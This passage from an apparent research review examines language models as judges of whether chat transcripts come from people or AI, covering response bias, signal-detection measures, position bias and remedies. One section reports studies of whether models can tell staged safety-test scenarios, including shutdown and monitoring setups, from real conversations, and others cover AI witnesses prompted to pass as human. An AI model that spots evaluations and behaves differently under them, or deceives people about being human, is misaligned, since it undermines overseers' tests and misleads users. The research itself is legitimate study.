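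St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found a similar habit in 21 models. They showed each model two answers to the same request, one its own and one from another model, and asked which was its own, presenting each pair in both orders. Models tended to pick whichever answer they thought was better, so they were nearly always right when the other writer was much weaker and did worse than chance when it was stronger. In the standard version of the test, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points the judging model scored above the other writer on a public leaderboard.

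Models still seem to have some ability to recognize their own text after accounting for this effect. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would do against a writer of equal rank, and the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model versions. But they did not control for the length or correctness of the answers, and neither they nor Bai and colleagues included human writers. A model that can't tell its own text from Claude's could still be very good at telling both from a person's.

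A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, may also contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use these activations to separate a model's own news summaries from human ones. Measuring how predictable each text was to the model worked less reliably. For one small model, Ministral-3-8B, the human summaries were mostly more predictable than its own, so a judge that treated predictable text as AI writing would usually be wrong in that case.

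An experiment on chats could separate these explanations by crossing judges and witnesses. Take several families, and choose an older and a newer model from each. Give all of them the same persona prompt, have each serve as a witness opposite real people, and then have each judge all the resulting pairs in both orders. For judge *j* and witness *w*, the analysis would estimate

log-odds of a correct verdict = *s*ⱼ + *d*𝓌 + *f* × (same family) + *t* × (judge newer than witness),

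where *s*ⱼ is the judge's general skill, *d*𝓌 is how easy the witness is to detect, and the terms in brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false. A positive *f* would mean that judges recognise their own family, and a negative *f* that they tend to mistake it for human. The value of *t* would show how much a judge gains from being newer than the witness.

All the combinations matter because one judge's results can't show whether it is better at detecting its own family or whether that family is easier for any judge to detect. Suppose an OpenAI judge detects 80% of OpenAI witnesses and 70% of Anthropic ones, while an Anthropic judge detects 75% of the OpenAI witnesses and 65% of the Anthropic ones. The gap is 10 points for both judges, so the OpenAI witnesses are easier to detect and the family effect is zero.

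Such an experiment would need many chats. With 557 pairs for each of the four combinations in this example, the family effect would have a standard error of about two points if the errors were unrelated, so the study could easily miss a three-point effect. Hager and colleagues call for tests of current judges on current witnesses, both within and across families, but the chats now in their benchmark don't allow such a test. Its only language-model witnesses come from OpenAI and Meta, and it has no results for a Meta judge.

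## Is a pair easier to judge than a single transcript?

A pair is usually easier, if the judge can tell people from AI systems at all. The judge can compare the two witnesses, and a judge that tends to answer "human" can't give that answer for both. Hager and colleagues tested GPTZero, the commercial detector, on the same chats both ways. It was right on 77% of single transcripts and 89% of pairs.

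The evidence for language models is indirect because the studies of single verdicts used older models and different chats. Many of those models called most witnesses human, so some of their apparent poor judgment may be response bias, which a forced choice would remove.

### Two studies of finished chats

The 2024 study by Rathi and colleagues used 500 single transcripts. Human readers were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. The original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time.

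Response bias cannot explain why GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored so low. Half of the witnesses were human, so a judge that always answered "human" would have scored 50%. GPT-4's score means it called AI witnesses human about 27 percentage points more often than it called people human. For GPT-3.5, the gap was 37 points. Both models apparently detected a real difference between people and AIs but treated it as evidence for the wrong answer. This makes it more likely that GPT-3.5's score of 40% on Inverse Turing Bench reflects the same mistake, and not just invalid answers.

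GPT-4 reached 58% accuracy when it saw 50 transcripts in one running conversation, which let it compare witnesses, as a judge can with a pair. Rathi and colleagues say this matches human accuracy, which they give as 58.2%, but elsewhere they give 58.2% as the pass rate of the human witnesses. If the human readers' accuracy was actually 48.6%, GPT-4 did clearly better than them once it saw the transcripts in one conversation.

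In 2025, Rathi and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and a fairer human comparison. The readers and interrogators in the earlier study came from different populations, which might have caused the gap between them, rather than the difference between reading and chatting. This time both groups came from the same population and took part over the same period. Fifty readers judged 50 chats each, which gave about four verdicts per chat.

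The readers were right 60% of the time and the interrogators 64%, which was not a significant difference. The two groups agreed 68% of the time, compared with 55% in the earlier study. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people with similar backgrounds have similar ideas of how humans and machines talk. An interrogator from the reader's own population may ask the questions the reader would have asked.

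GPT-4o judged the same chats in separate sessions, with the same instructions as the readers, and was right 49% of the time. It correctly identified 92% of the people but only 25% of the AI systems, and labelled 81% of all witnesses human.

GPT-4o agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. Rathi and colleagues measured this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54 among the readers and 0.43 between readers and interrogators. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.20 with the interrogators and 0.27 with the readers' consensus.

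The bias alone accounts for part of this shortfall. The interrogators called about 51% of witnesses human and GPT-4o called 81% human, so they had to disagree on at least 30% of the chats. Kappa therefore could not have been higher than about 0.4, however well GPT-4o ranked the witnesses. The bias is a failing by Watt's criterion, under which a machine must reproduce people's verdicts, but it may be fairly easy to correct if the goal is accurate verdicts.

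### Models that question, chat or listen

A model that asks its own questions can still be biased toward answering "human" and can still rate AIs as more likely than people to be human. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven models from early 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each asked a hidden partner up to ten questions. Across 238 tests and 1,714 questions, they identified an AI partner as AI only three times. On average, they gave AI partners an 88% probability of being human, and people 78%.

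Both averages are high, which suggests response bias, but the AI partners' average is higher than the human partners'. A forced choice would not correct that difference. If the models had chosen which of two partners seemed more human, they would probably have chosen the AI more often than the person. The models' questions were most often about feelings, memory and behaviour, and an AI system instructed to pass as human can talk fluently about all three.

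In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in group chats. Each room held four participants, who talked for three minutes and then named everyone they thought was human. The agents ran on small open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B. The 17 people were 72% accurate and the AI agents were 47% accurate. The agents called too many participants human.

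The scoring is somewhat unclear. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else. Under that rule, guessing would score 12.5% and the agents did well. But they describe the agents' performance as poor and break down accuracy by the model being judged, which suggests that they scored each participant separately. If so, the agents did no better than a coin flip.

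These agents could compare several witnesses but still leaned toward "human". They did not know how many of the witnesses were human, so they could label them all human. Comparison can prevent this response bias only if the judge also knows how many witnesses are human, as it does in a paired verdict.

An uneven mix also makes accuracy misleading in the speech study *Human or Machine?*. Its test set had 430 dialogues. About a third were between two people, another third were between a person and a speech system, and the rest were synthetic dialogues made to sound human. A judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, higher than any of the nine models.

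GPT-4o's audio version scored lower overall than SeaLLMs-Audio but was better at telling human dialogues from those with a speech system. It correctly identified 96% of the human dialogues, 27% of those with a speech system and 1% of the synthetic ones, for a total of 41%. SeaLLMs-Audio had the opposite bias. It correctly identified 11% of the human dialogues, 85% of those with a speech system and 73% of the synthetic ones, for a total of 57%. But it hardly distinguished the first two kinds, since it called 11% of the human dialogues and 15% of those with a speech system human, compared with 96% and 73% for GPT-4o.

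### Separating skill from bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, offers a way to measure skill and bias separately. The theory models the judge's impression of how human a witness seems as a number. This number varies from chat to chat, but for a skilled judge it is higher on average for people than for AI systems. The judge answers "human" whenever the number is above some cutoff.

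Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the cutoff lies. A very low cutoff makes the judge call nearly everyone human, but it does not change *d*′.

The formula, as Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, apply it to yes-or-no tasks, becomes

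*d*′ = *z*(human pass rate) − *z*(AI pass rate).

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The cutoff's distance from the neutral midpoint is

*c* = −½ × [*z*(human pass rate) + *z*(AI pass rate)],

and a negative value means that the judge leans toward "human".

Rathi and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their published rates allow it. GPT-4o judged 92% of people and 75% of AI systems to be human. Since *z*(0.92) is 1.405 and *z*(0.75) is 0.674, its *d*′ is 0.73. The table gives the corresponding figures for the human judges.

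| Judge | People called human | AI systems called human | Accuracy | Sensitivity *d*′ | Cutoff *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 | −1.04 |
| Displaced readers | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Live interrogators | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 | −0.15 |

By this measure, GPT-4o could tell people from AI systems about as well as the readers could, and its lower accuracy came from its cutoff. Rathi and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that GPT-4o is less sensitive to the difference than people are. It could still be somewhat worse or better than the readers, because the 95% interval for its *d*′ runs from about 0.5 to 1.0 if it judged all 616 chats.

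### What the second transcript adds

With a pair, the judge needs no cutoff. It can simply choose the witness who seems more human. The difference between the two impressions has an average of *d*′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up. The judge is right whenever the difference favours the person, so

paired accuracy = Φ(*d*′ / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a point. For GPT-4o this is Φ(0.517), or 70%. The same formula gives 69% for the readers and 72% for the interrogators. These are predictions, because none of these judges saw the chats in pairs.

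GPT-4o would therefore gain about 21 points, mostly from removing the bias. With a neutral cutoff, it would score Φ(*d*′ / 2), or 64%, on single transcripts, which is 15 points more than it actually scored. Seeing the second witness would add the other 6 points.

The prediction assumes that impressions follow normal curves with the same spread for people and AI systems, and that the judge is as sensitive with two transcripts as with one. Lesmes and colleagues tested the second assumption on people looking for faint visual patterns and found that the two kinds of task gave very similar results. But a transcript takes much longer to absorb than a flash on a screen, and a second one could distract the judge or help it notice a useful contrast.

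The assumption that all AI witnesses fit a single normal curve is wrong here, because some were much more convincing than others. This table applies the formula to each of the four main witnesses separately, comparing the readers' verdicts on that witness with the 73% pass rate of real people.

| AI witness | Readers who called it human | Predicted accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 12% | 90% |
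| GPT-4o, told only to persuade the interrogator that it was human | 30% | 79% |
| GPT-4o as a sarcastic, moody person | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o writing informally, with spelling and grammar errors | 84% | 39% |

Readers would judge the informal witness less accurately in a pair than in a single transcript. On an equal number of single chats with people and with this witness, they would be right about 45% of the time, because they judged the AI to be human more often than they did real people. In a direct comparison, they would base nearly every verdict on that mistaken impression. GPT-4o also judged this witness to be human 95% of the time, so its predicted accuracy is 43% on pairs that include this witness, compared with 96% on pairs that include ELIZA.

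Something similar happened in the three-party games behind Inverse Turing Bench, where Hager and colleagues report that interrogators were right on only 40% of the pairs in which the AI had a persona prompt. The chats and the persona were different, but the result confirms that a forced choice doesn't keep judges from being fooled by an AI that seems more human than people do.

### GPTZero on the same chats both ways

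GPTZero provides a cleaner test of the theory because it gives each chat a probability of being human without using the other chat. Hager and colleagues turned these scores into a paired verdict by choosing the chat with the higher probability. Since neither chat can affect the other's score, GPTZero's whole gain on pairs comes from comparing the two scores instead of labelling each chat separately.

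When GPTZero saw only the witnesses' messages, it labelled 77.4% of single chats correctly. If it had no response bias, that accuracy implies a *d*′ of 1.50 and a paired accuracy of 86%. Its actual paired accuracy was 89.4%. The prediction accounts for most of the 12-point gain from judging pairs but is about 4 points too low, a slightly larger gap than chance would usually produce.

A bias towards one label when judging single chats could explain the rest. For example, a detector that recognised 93% of one kind of witness and 62% of the other would score about 77% on single chats and 89% on pairs. Hager and colleagues do not report how GPTZero's errors divided between people and AI systems, which would show whether it had such a bias. GPTZero can also label a text "mixed", and they do not say how they counted that answer.

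Another possible explanation is that the two chats in a pair are not independent. The same interrogator wrote to both witnesses at the same time, often asking both the same thing. If a dull question makes both witnesses sound more machine-like, the effect cancels out when the judge compares them. With a correlation *r* between the two impressions, the formula becomes

paired accuracy = Φ(*d*′ / √(2(1 − *r*))),

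and a correlation of 0.28 would raise the prediction from 86% to 89.4% without any response bias.

Hager and colleagues could test the two explanations without running GPTZero again by comparing each human chat's score with the scores of AI chats from other pairs. If accuracy fell to about 86%, the shared interrogator would account for the extra points. If it stayed near 89%, response bias would be the better explanation.

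For language models, researchers could run the equivalent experiment by asking for single and paired verdicts on the same chats. Each single verdict would need a rating, so that they could work out how often the model ranked the person above the AI. They could then compare that figure with how often the model picked the person when given both chats together. Any difference would show whether a second transcript helps or confuses the model, apart from its effect on the bias.

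### New biases in a forced choice

Position bias can still affect a forced choice, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes. The next section covers research on order effects, including a study of realism in which pairing made the verdicts worse.

The wording of the question can matter too. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT models two short answers to a question about a story, one written by a person and one by an AI. They asked the judges to pick the human answer half of the time and the AI answer the other half. A consistent judge would do equally well on both questions, because identifying one writer also identifies the other.

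GPT-4 did better than chance when asked which of two answers came from an AI, with a sensitivity of 0.79, but it usually chose the AI's answer when asked which came from a human, with a sensitivity of −1.11. It tended to pick the longer answer whichever question it was asked, and its own answers were mostly longer than people's. It also favored the answer that came first.

GPT-5 had neither problem to any great extent. It judged answers by people and by GPT-5, and its sensitivity was 2.09 when looking for the AI and 2.01 when looking for the human. People who judged the same answers scored 0.77 and 0.27. (These figures are not comparable with those in the table above. Zhao and colleagues calculated them from choices of position, which makes them larger by a factor of √2. With only four verdicts per order, a perfect judge would get about 2.56.)

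GPT-4's results show that a forced choice can hide a preference for whichever text stands out, although the answers were not chats and the AI systems were not trying to pass as human. Inverse Turing Bench has models identify only the human. Having them identify the AI as well, in a separate question, would reveal any model that gives the same letter both times.

### Single transcripts in practice

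Pairs also help little when the judge can barely tell the two kinds of transcript apart. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, and judged whether the therapist was an AI. They marked as AI 57% of one model's transcripts, 60% of another's and 51% of the human therapists'. These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.2, so the experts would be right on roughly 55% of pairs. They agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.11.

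Outside experiments, a judge seldom has two transcripts known to contain exactly one AI. A moderator reviewing two suspicious accounts, for example, doesn't know whether one, both or neither belongs to a person. If both are AI systems, a moderator who has to pick one as the AI will wrongly label the other human.

The operator of a model that judges single transcripts can still correct its response bias by asking it to rate how likely the witness is to be an AI, instead of asking for a label, and choosing the cutoff using chats whose witnesses are known to be human or AI. For GPT-4o, this could bring most of the predicted benefit of a pair, if its ratings ranked the witnesses well enough. Rathi and colleagues did find that GPT-4o was right more often when it was more confident.

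But a strong bias toward "human" can work better than a neutral cutoff when most of the witnesses are human. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are AI systems. At the rates that Rathi and colleagues measured, GPT-4o, which has this bias, would flag about 12 of the 50, along with 76 real people. With a neutral cutoff, it would flag 32 of the AI systems but also about 340 people. The same bias causes many errors when most of the witnesses are AI.

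## Does the order of the two transcripts change the verdict?

The order probably changes the verdict for some judges, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on Inverse Turing Bench. In other judging tasks, language models have changed their choice on anywhere from one pair in seven to more than half of all pairs when the two texts were swapped. Some models favour the first text and others the second.

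*Position bias* is a tendency to choose the transcript in a particular position, regardless of its content. Researchers detect it with a *swap test*, in which they show the judge the same pair in both orders and check whether it chooses the same transcript each time. A judge that chooses the same position both times has chosen a different transcript each time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip.

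### What flips do to a score

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. On 35 pairs it picks the human both times, on 25 it picks the AI both times, and on 40 it picks the same position both times. It is right once on each of those 40, because the human is in the chosen position in only one of the two orders. Of its 200 verdicts, 70 + 40 = 110 are right, so its accuracy is 55%. On the 60 pairs where it picks the same transcript both times, its accuracy is 35/60, or 58.3%.

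In general, if the judge flips on a share *f* of the pairs and has accuracy *c* on the others, then

average accuracy = *f*/2 + (1 − *f*) × *c* = 50% + (1 − *f*) × (*c* − 50%).

Flips therefore move the judge's overall accuracy closer to 50%. In the example, the judge is 8.3 points above chance on the consistent pairs, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 5 points above chance overall.

The formula also gives the expected score when the judge sees each pair only once, if the human comes first in half the pairs. Without that balance, a judge's preference for one position can raise or lower the score. If the judge in the example always chose the first transcript as the human's on its 40 flipped pairs, it would score 75% when every human came first and 35% when every human came second.

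If the AI's transcript comes first in half of the pairs, position bias alone can't push a judge's accuracy below 50%, except by chance. It raises the accuracy of a judge that is usually wrong towards 50%, so without any position bias, GPT-3.5 might have scored even lower than 40% on Inverse Turing Bench.

The flip rate also includes flips caused by randomness. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would, on average, choose the same place in both orders on half the pairs, without favouring either place. Counting the flips towards each place separately helps to distinguish randomness from a lean. If *f*₁ is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses whichever transcript comes first in both orders, and *f*₂ the share on which it chooses whichever comes second, the flip rate is *f*₁ + *f*₂ and the lean towards the first place is *f*₁ − *f*₂. The coin tosser has an expected flip rate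 of 50% and an expected lean of zero.

### Limits on the bias in Inverse Turing Bench

The benchmark's correct answers are split almost evenly between the first and second transcript, but we can't tell from that how many verdicts would change if the order were swapped. Hager and colleagues report no test with the order swapped, and no later study appears to have run one on these chats.

The published scores put an upper limit on the flip rate. About half the verdicts on flip-prone pairs will be wrong, so the flip rate can't be much more than twice the error rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 78%, the limit is about 44%. The limit is 8% on pairs without a persona prompt, where the model scored 96%, and 82% on pairs with one, where it scored 59%.

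The 59% could therefore arise in two ways. Opus 4.6 may slightly favour the right witness whatever the order, or it may reliably identify the human in about a fifth of these pairs and choose by position in the rest. A swap test would distinguish the two, but would require 557 more verdicts per judge.

Hager and colleagues could estimate the lean, *f*₁ − *f*₂, from the verdicts they already have. The estimate is the difference between a judge's accuracy when the human is in Transcript A and its accuracy when the human is in B. For a judge that is right 78% of the time, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a lean of more than 7 points would probably show up. But the estimate would miss flips in opposite directions, because they cancel out.

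### Telling real transcripts from staged ones

The closest evidence comes from research on whether safety tests look real. Developers often test an AI system in staged scenarios, and the results may mislead them if the system notices the staging. One measure of how real the tests look is the *realism win rate*, the share of pairs in which a judge ranks a staged transcript as more realistic than a real one. As in Inverse Turing Bench, the judge compares two transcripts, and the right answer is known. But both conversations include an AI assistant, and the judge decides which situation was real.

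In March and April 2026, Menon tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges of realism. The ten synthetic transcripts came from Petri, a tool that has one model stage a scenario for another. In five, a coding assistant learns that it will be shut down and replaced, and in the other five, it finds a system that monitors its actions. The ten real transcripts came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The judges compared every synthetic transcript with every real one three times in each order, for a total of 300 comparisons per scenario.

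Both judges rated the synthetic transcripts as more realistic when they came second. The transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher in second place than in first with Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning changed too. It wrote that one synthetic transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but called it "a genuine research implementation" when it came second. Copying from the prompt's sample answer can't explain this, since that answer ranks the first transcript as more realistic.

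Averaged over both orders, the synthetic transcripts won 28% to 45% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and about 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. But when the same models rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, every synthetic transcript had a lower average rating than every real one, so choosing by these ratings would have given the synthetic transcripts a win rate of 0%.

Position bias explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's errors on pairs. If every verdict that changed when the order was swapped favoured the second position, those changes would account for 15 to 22 points of its average win rates. The remaining errors would be on pairs it got wrong in both orders. This contradicts the usual expectation that a pair is easier to judge than a single transcript. Menon suggests that the models become less certain when a second transcript is present.

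The sample is small because each scenario's 300 comparisons reuse the same five synthetic and ten real transcripts, so one unusual transcript could affect many of them. Both judges also come from Anthropic. However, Menon found the same bias in Sonnet 4.5 with synthetic transcripts made by a different method. In a trial of 50 comparisons with those transcripts, Opus 4.5 never chose the synthetic one, even when it came second, so the task was too easy for position bias to cause errors.

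Newer models may find the task easier still. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same prompt and balanced the order in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Ordinary Petri transcripts won only 2% of comparisons when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and 1% when GPT-5.5 was. These judges therefore changed their verdict with the order on at most about 4% and 2% of pairs, respectively. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that putting the system prompt and tool descriptions before the conversation instead of after it changed the win rates, especially for Claude Opus 4.7.

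### Different judges, different directions

In most research on position bias, models judge which of two texts is better. There is often no agreed answer, but a swap test can still detect bias because the order of the texts doesn't affect which one is better.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of news articles. They kept the summaries to similar lengths and showed 1,200 pairs in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries. The flip rate ranged from 24% to 53%. The table shows how often each model chose the same position in both orders.

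| Judge | Article before: first place twice | Article before: second place twice | Article after: first place twice | Article after: second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

When the article came before the summaries, swapping the summaries changed DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict about as often as it would for a judge choosing at random, but in nearly all those cases DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first. When the article came after the summaries, it favoured the second one instead. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A judge's position bias can therefore depend on the prompt's layout, so a measurement with one layout may not hold for another.

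Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. But the summaries in pairs whose verdicts flipped were hardly more alike than those in other pairs, so a researcher couldn't find the unreliable verdicts by looking for similar texts.

In another test on news summaries, *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to even, at 68 to 38. Haiku 4.5 scored 47% on Inverse Turing Bench. If it favours the second transcript as strongly there, its score would be close to 50% however well it could tell the witnesses apart.

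Judges in *MEDit-Bench* (2026) instead tended to favor the first option when they compared videos edited by people and by AI. The human version won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeating a comparison in the same order gave very consistent verdicts, so repetition alone would not have exposed the bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise treats a judge's consistency under fixed conditions as separate from its position bias.

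In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the sounder of two plans for a machine learning experiment, one of which contained a deliberate flaw. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of its verdicts, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the 1,858 pairs. It was right in just one order on 871 pairs (47%), compared with 261 (14%) for GPT-5.5. Verdicts would probably flip less often on a less selective set, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders.

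Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have nearly equal scores on Inverse Turing Bench, but their flip rates could still differ. For example, if Opus 4.6 flipped on 30% of the benchmark's pairs and GPT-5.5 on 10%, Opus 4.6 would be right on about 90% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, and GPT-5.5 on about 79%.

In Tampered ML, Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the flawed plan in one order but not the other. In these cases, its reasoning for the right verdict correctly explained the flaw 92% of the time, so the flips were not just guesses. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often identify a flaw but dismiss it as standard practice or give it too little weight. A model judging chats could similarly identify the same clue in both orders but interpret it differently in each.

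People are also sensitive to order. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges of debates were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

### Remedies

Putting the human's transcript first or second at random keeps a judge's bias towards one position from consistently favouring the right or wrong answer. It also keeps one AI witness from looking more convincing than another only because its transcript was more often in the favoured position. But the verdicts on some pairs still depend on the order, and the judge's score is still closer to 50% than it would be without the bias.

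Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results gives the same expected accuracy as random order, which is 55% in the example above, but removes the random variation from which pairs appear in which order. With 557 pairs and a flip rate of 40%, that variation has a standard error of 1.3 points. Using both orders also reveals which verdicts are unreliable, but the judge must read every pair twice. *Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether a model's internal activations while it reads one order can predict a flip, which could make the second reading unnecessary.

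A stricter method counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The judge in the example would then score 35%. A judge that guessed would score 25%, so these scores are not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

Averaging can do more if the judge gives probabilities instead of letters. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, assume that a judge has a preference *s* for one text over the other and a position effect *b*. The log-odds that it chooses the preferred text are

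*s* + *b* when that text comes first, and *s* − *b* when it comes second.

If *s* is 1 in favour of the human transcript and *b* is 2, the log-odds are 3 and −1, so the judge gives the human transcript a 95% chance when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. Its letter answers would conflict, but the average probability is 61%, which gives the right verdict. Averaging the log-odds gives 1, or a probability of 73%, which is the judge's preference without the position effect. Averaging the probabilities understates this preference, which wouldn't change the verdict on this pair but could distort a ranking built from many comparisons.

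If the two verdicts conflict, a researcher can break the tie by keeping the more confident one. In the example with 100 pairs, this would raise accuracy from 55% to 59% if the more confident verdict were right on 60% of the flipped pairs. If it were right on only half of them, accuracy would stay at 55%.

This remedy can give every pair a verdict, but it works only if the judge's confidence is informative. Ebadian and colleagues asked for high, medium or low confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "high" every time, which would leave all its conflicts unresolved. Several other models reported lower confidence when the sound plan came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders. Position can therefore bias the confidence ratings as well as the verdicts. This bias would cancel out if it were equally strong for right and wrong choices, but it may not be.

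**Abstention.** A researcher can discard the pairs on which the judge's verdict changes with the order. In the example, this raises accuracy to 58.3% but leaves 40 pairs without a verdict. It doesn't remove the 25 pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders.

Letting the judge itself answer "equal" has a less predictable effect. Zarei and colleagues found that adding this option alone made verdicts less consistent between orders in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge answered "equal" in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, but in the layout that put the article before the summaries, its flip rate still rose from 53% to 70%.

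The option to answer "equal" worked better when judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis before choosing. Combining the analysis with the option reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and answered "equal" both times in 51% to 67%. If exactly one witness is human, "equal" can only mean that the judge doesn't know, so a judge this cautious would leave most pairs undecided.

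**Statistical correction.** A researcher can estimate a judge's position effect from many pairs and subtract it from later verdicts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single reading of a pair can't separate the judge's preference between the transcripts from the position effect. For example, log-odds of 3 could come from a preference of 3 with no position effect, or from a preference of 1 with a position effect of 2. Reading the pair in both orders separates the two. Once the researcher knows the position effect, one reading of each new pair may be enough if the judge reports probabilities, much as a better cutoff can correct a bias towards "human" in single verdicts.

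Cai and colleagues tested a correction of this kind with five order-sensitive judges on three sets of human preferences. The correction remained stable when only 5% of the comparisons were in the swapped order, while simply pooling the verdicts gave much worse results. But their model assumes that each judge has one constant position effect. DeepSeek-V3.1's reversal when the article moved shows that an estimate from one prompt can fail with another, and the effect may also vary from pair to pair. The correction also doesn't help when a judge mistakes an AI for the human in both orders. Cai and colleagues address agreement with people separately, using a limited number of human verdicts.

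If each transcript is rated alone and the one with the higher rating is chosen, the order of the pair can't affect the verdict. GPTZero's paired verdicts on Inverse Turing Bench work this way, so they have no position bias.

For language models, though, separate ratings can lose useful information. They worked better than paired comparisons in Menon's study, but in Tampered ML they reduced every model's accuracy by 4 to 19 points. The material may explain the difference. In Tampered ML, the flawed plan typically differed from the sound one in only 2% of its text, so a judge could easily miss the flaw without seeing the other plan. Two chats with different witnesses differ throughout, as Menon's transcripts did, but only a test would show which method suits them better.

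Separate ratings can also have order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that when a prompt describes each possible score, some models favour the score described first and others the one described last. When a model rates several criteria at once, as it does with the 32 statements in Hasan and colleagues' design, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Averaging ratings over different orders of the score descriptions brought strongly biased models closer to people's ratings. Three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

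## Which cues of style mislead the judges?

The largest known effect comes from the persona prompt, which instructed some AI witnesses to write as a young, introverted gamer who uses slang. The table shows the accuracy Hager and colleagues report for the two best language models and the original interrogators, with and without this prompt.

| Judge | No persona (286 pairs) | Persona (271 pairs) | Drop in points |
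|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% | 35.8 |
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% | 28.7 |

On 271 pairs, the standard error for a judge who guesses is 3.0 points. Both models therefore probably still do a little better than chance against the persona, and people do clearly worse than chance. People do worse because the AI usually seemed more human to them than the real person did.

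The two columns contain different mixes of AI systems, because ELIZA and GPT-4o never had the persona. This could exaggerate the drop in accuracy if those two were easy to spot, and both judges did identify ELIZA in all 61 of its pairs. Even if they also got all 80 GPT-4o pairs right, Opus 4.6 would have been right on 133 of the other 145 pairs without a persona (92%), and GPT-5.5 on 126 (87%). Those 145 pairs involve GPT-4.5 and LLaMA in nearly the same proportions as the persona pairs do, so the persona lowers Opus 4.6's accuracy by at least 33 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by at least 29.

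### One score, two very different tasks

If a share *s* of the pairs have a persona witness, the expected score for Opus 4.6 is

accuracy = *s* × 59.0% + (1 − *s*) × 95.8%.

In the benchmark, 271 of the 557 pairs are persona pairs (*s* = 48.7%), which gives the published score of 77.9%. The same judge would score 92% if one pair in ten were a persona pair, and 59% if all of them were.

The mix of pairs with and without the persona can also change how the judges rank. The persona hardly affects GPTZero's accuracy, and GPTZero beats Opus 4.6 on pairs with the persona but not on the others.

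The 59% figure is more relevant for detecting fraud, because someone who sets out to impersonate people will probably write a persona prompt. But it comes from a single persona, and a different one might fool the models more or less often. Hager and colleagues list the lack of other personas as a limitation.

It is also unclear which part of the persona misleads the judges, because the prompt changes the witness's interests, temperament, professed knowledge and spelling at once. Hager and colleagues analysed the judges' errors in more detail but withheld the results, because a list of exploitable cues could encourage people to tune their systems to the benchmark. The public evidence about particular cues comes from the reasons judges give and from a separate study of conversational traits.

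### The reasons judges give

Rathi and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons GPT-4o and human judges gave for their verdicts. GPT-4o was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of an AI, and an informal tone or humour as signs of a human.

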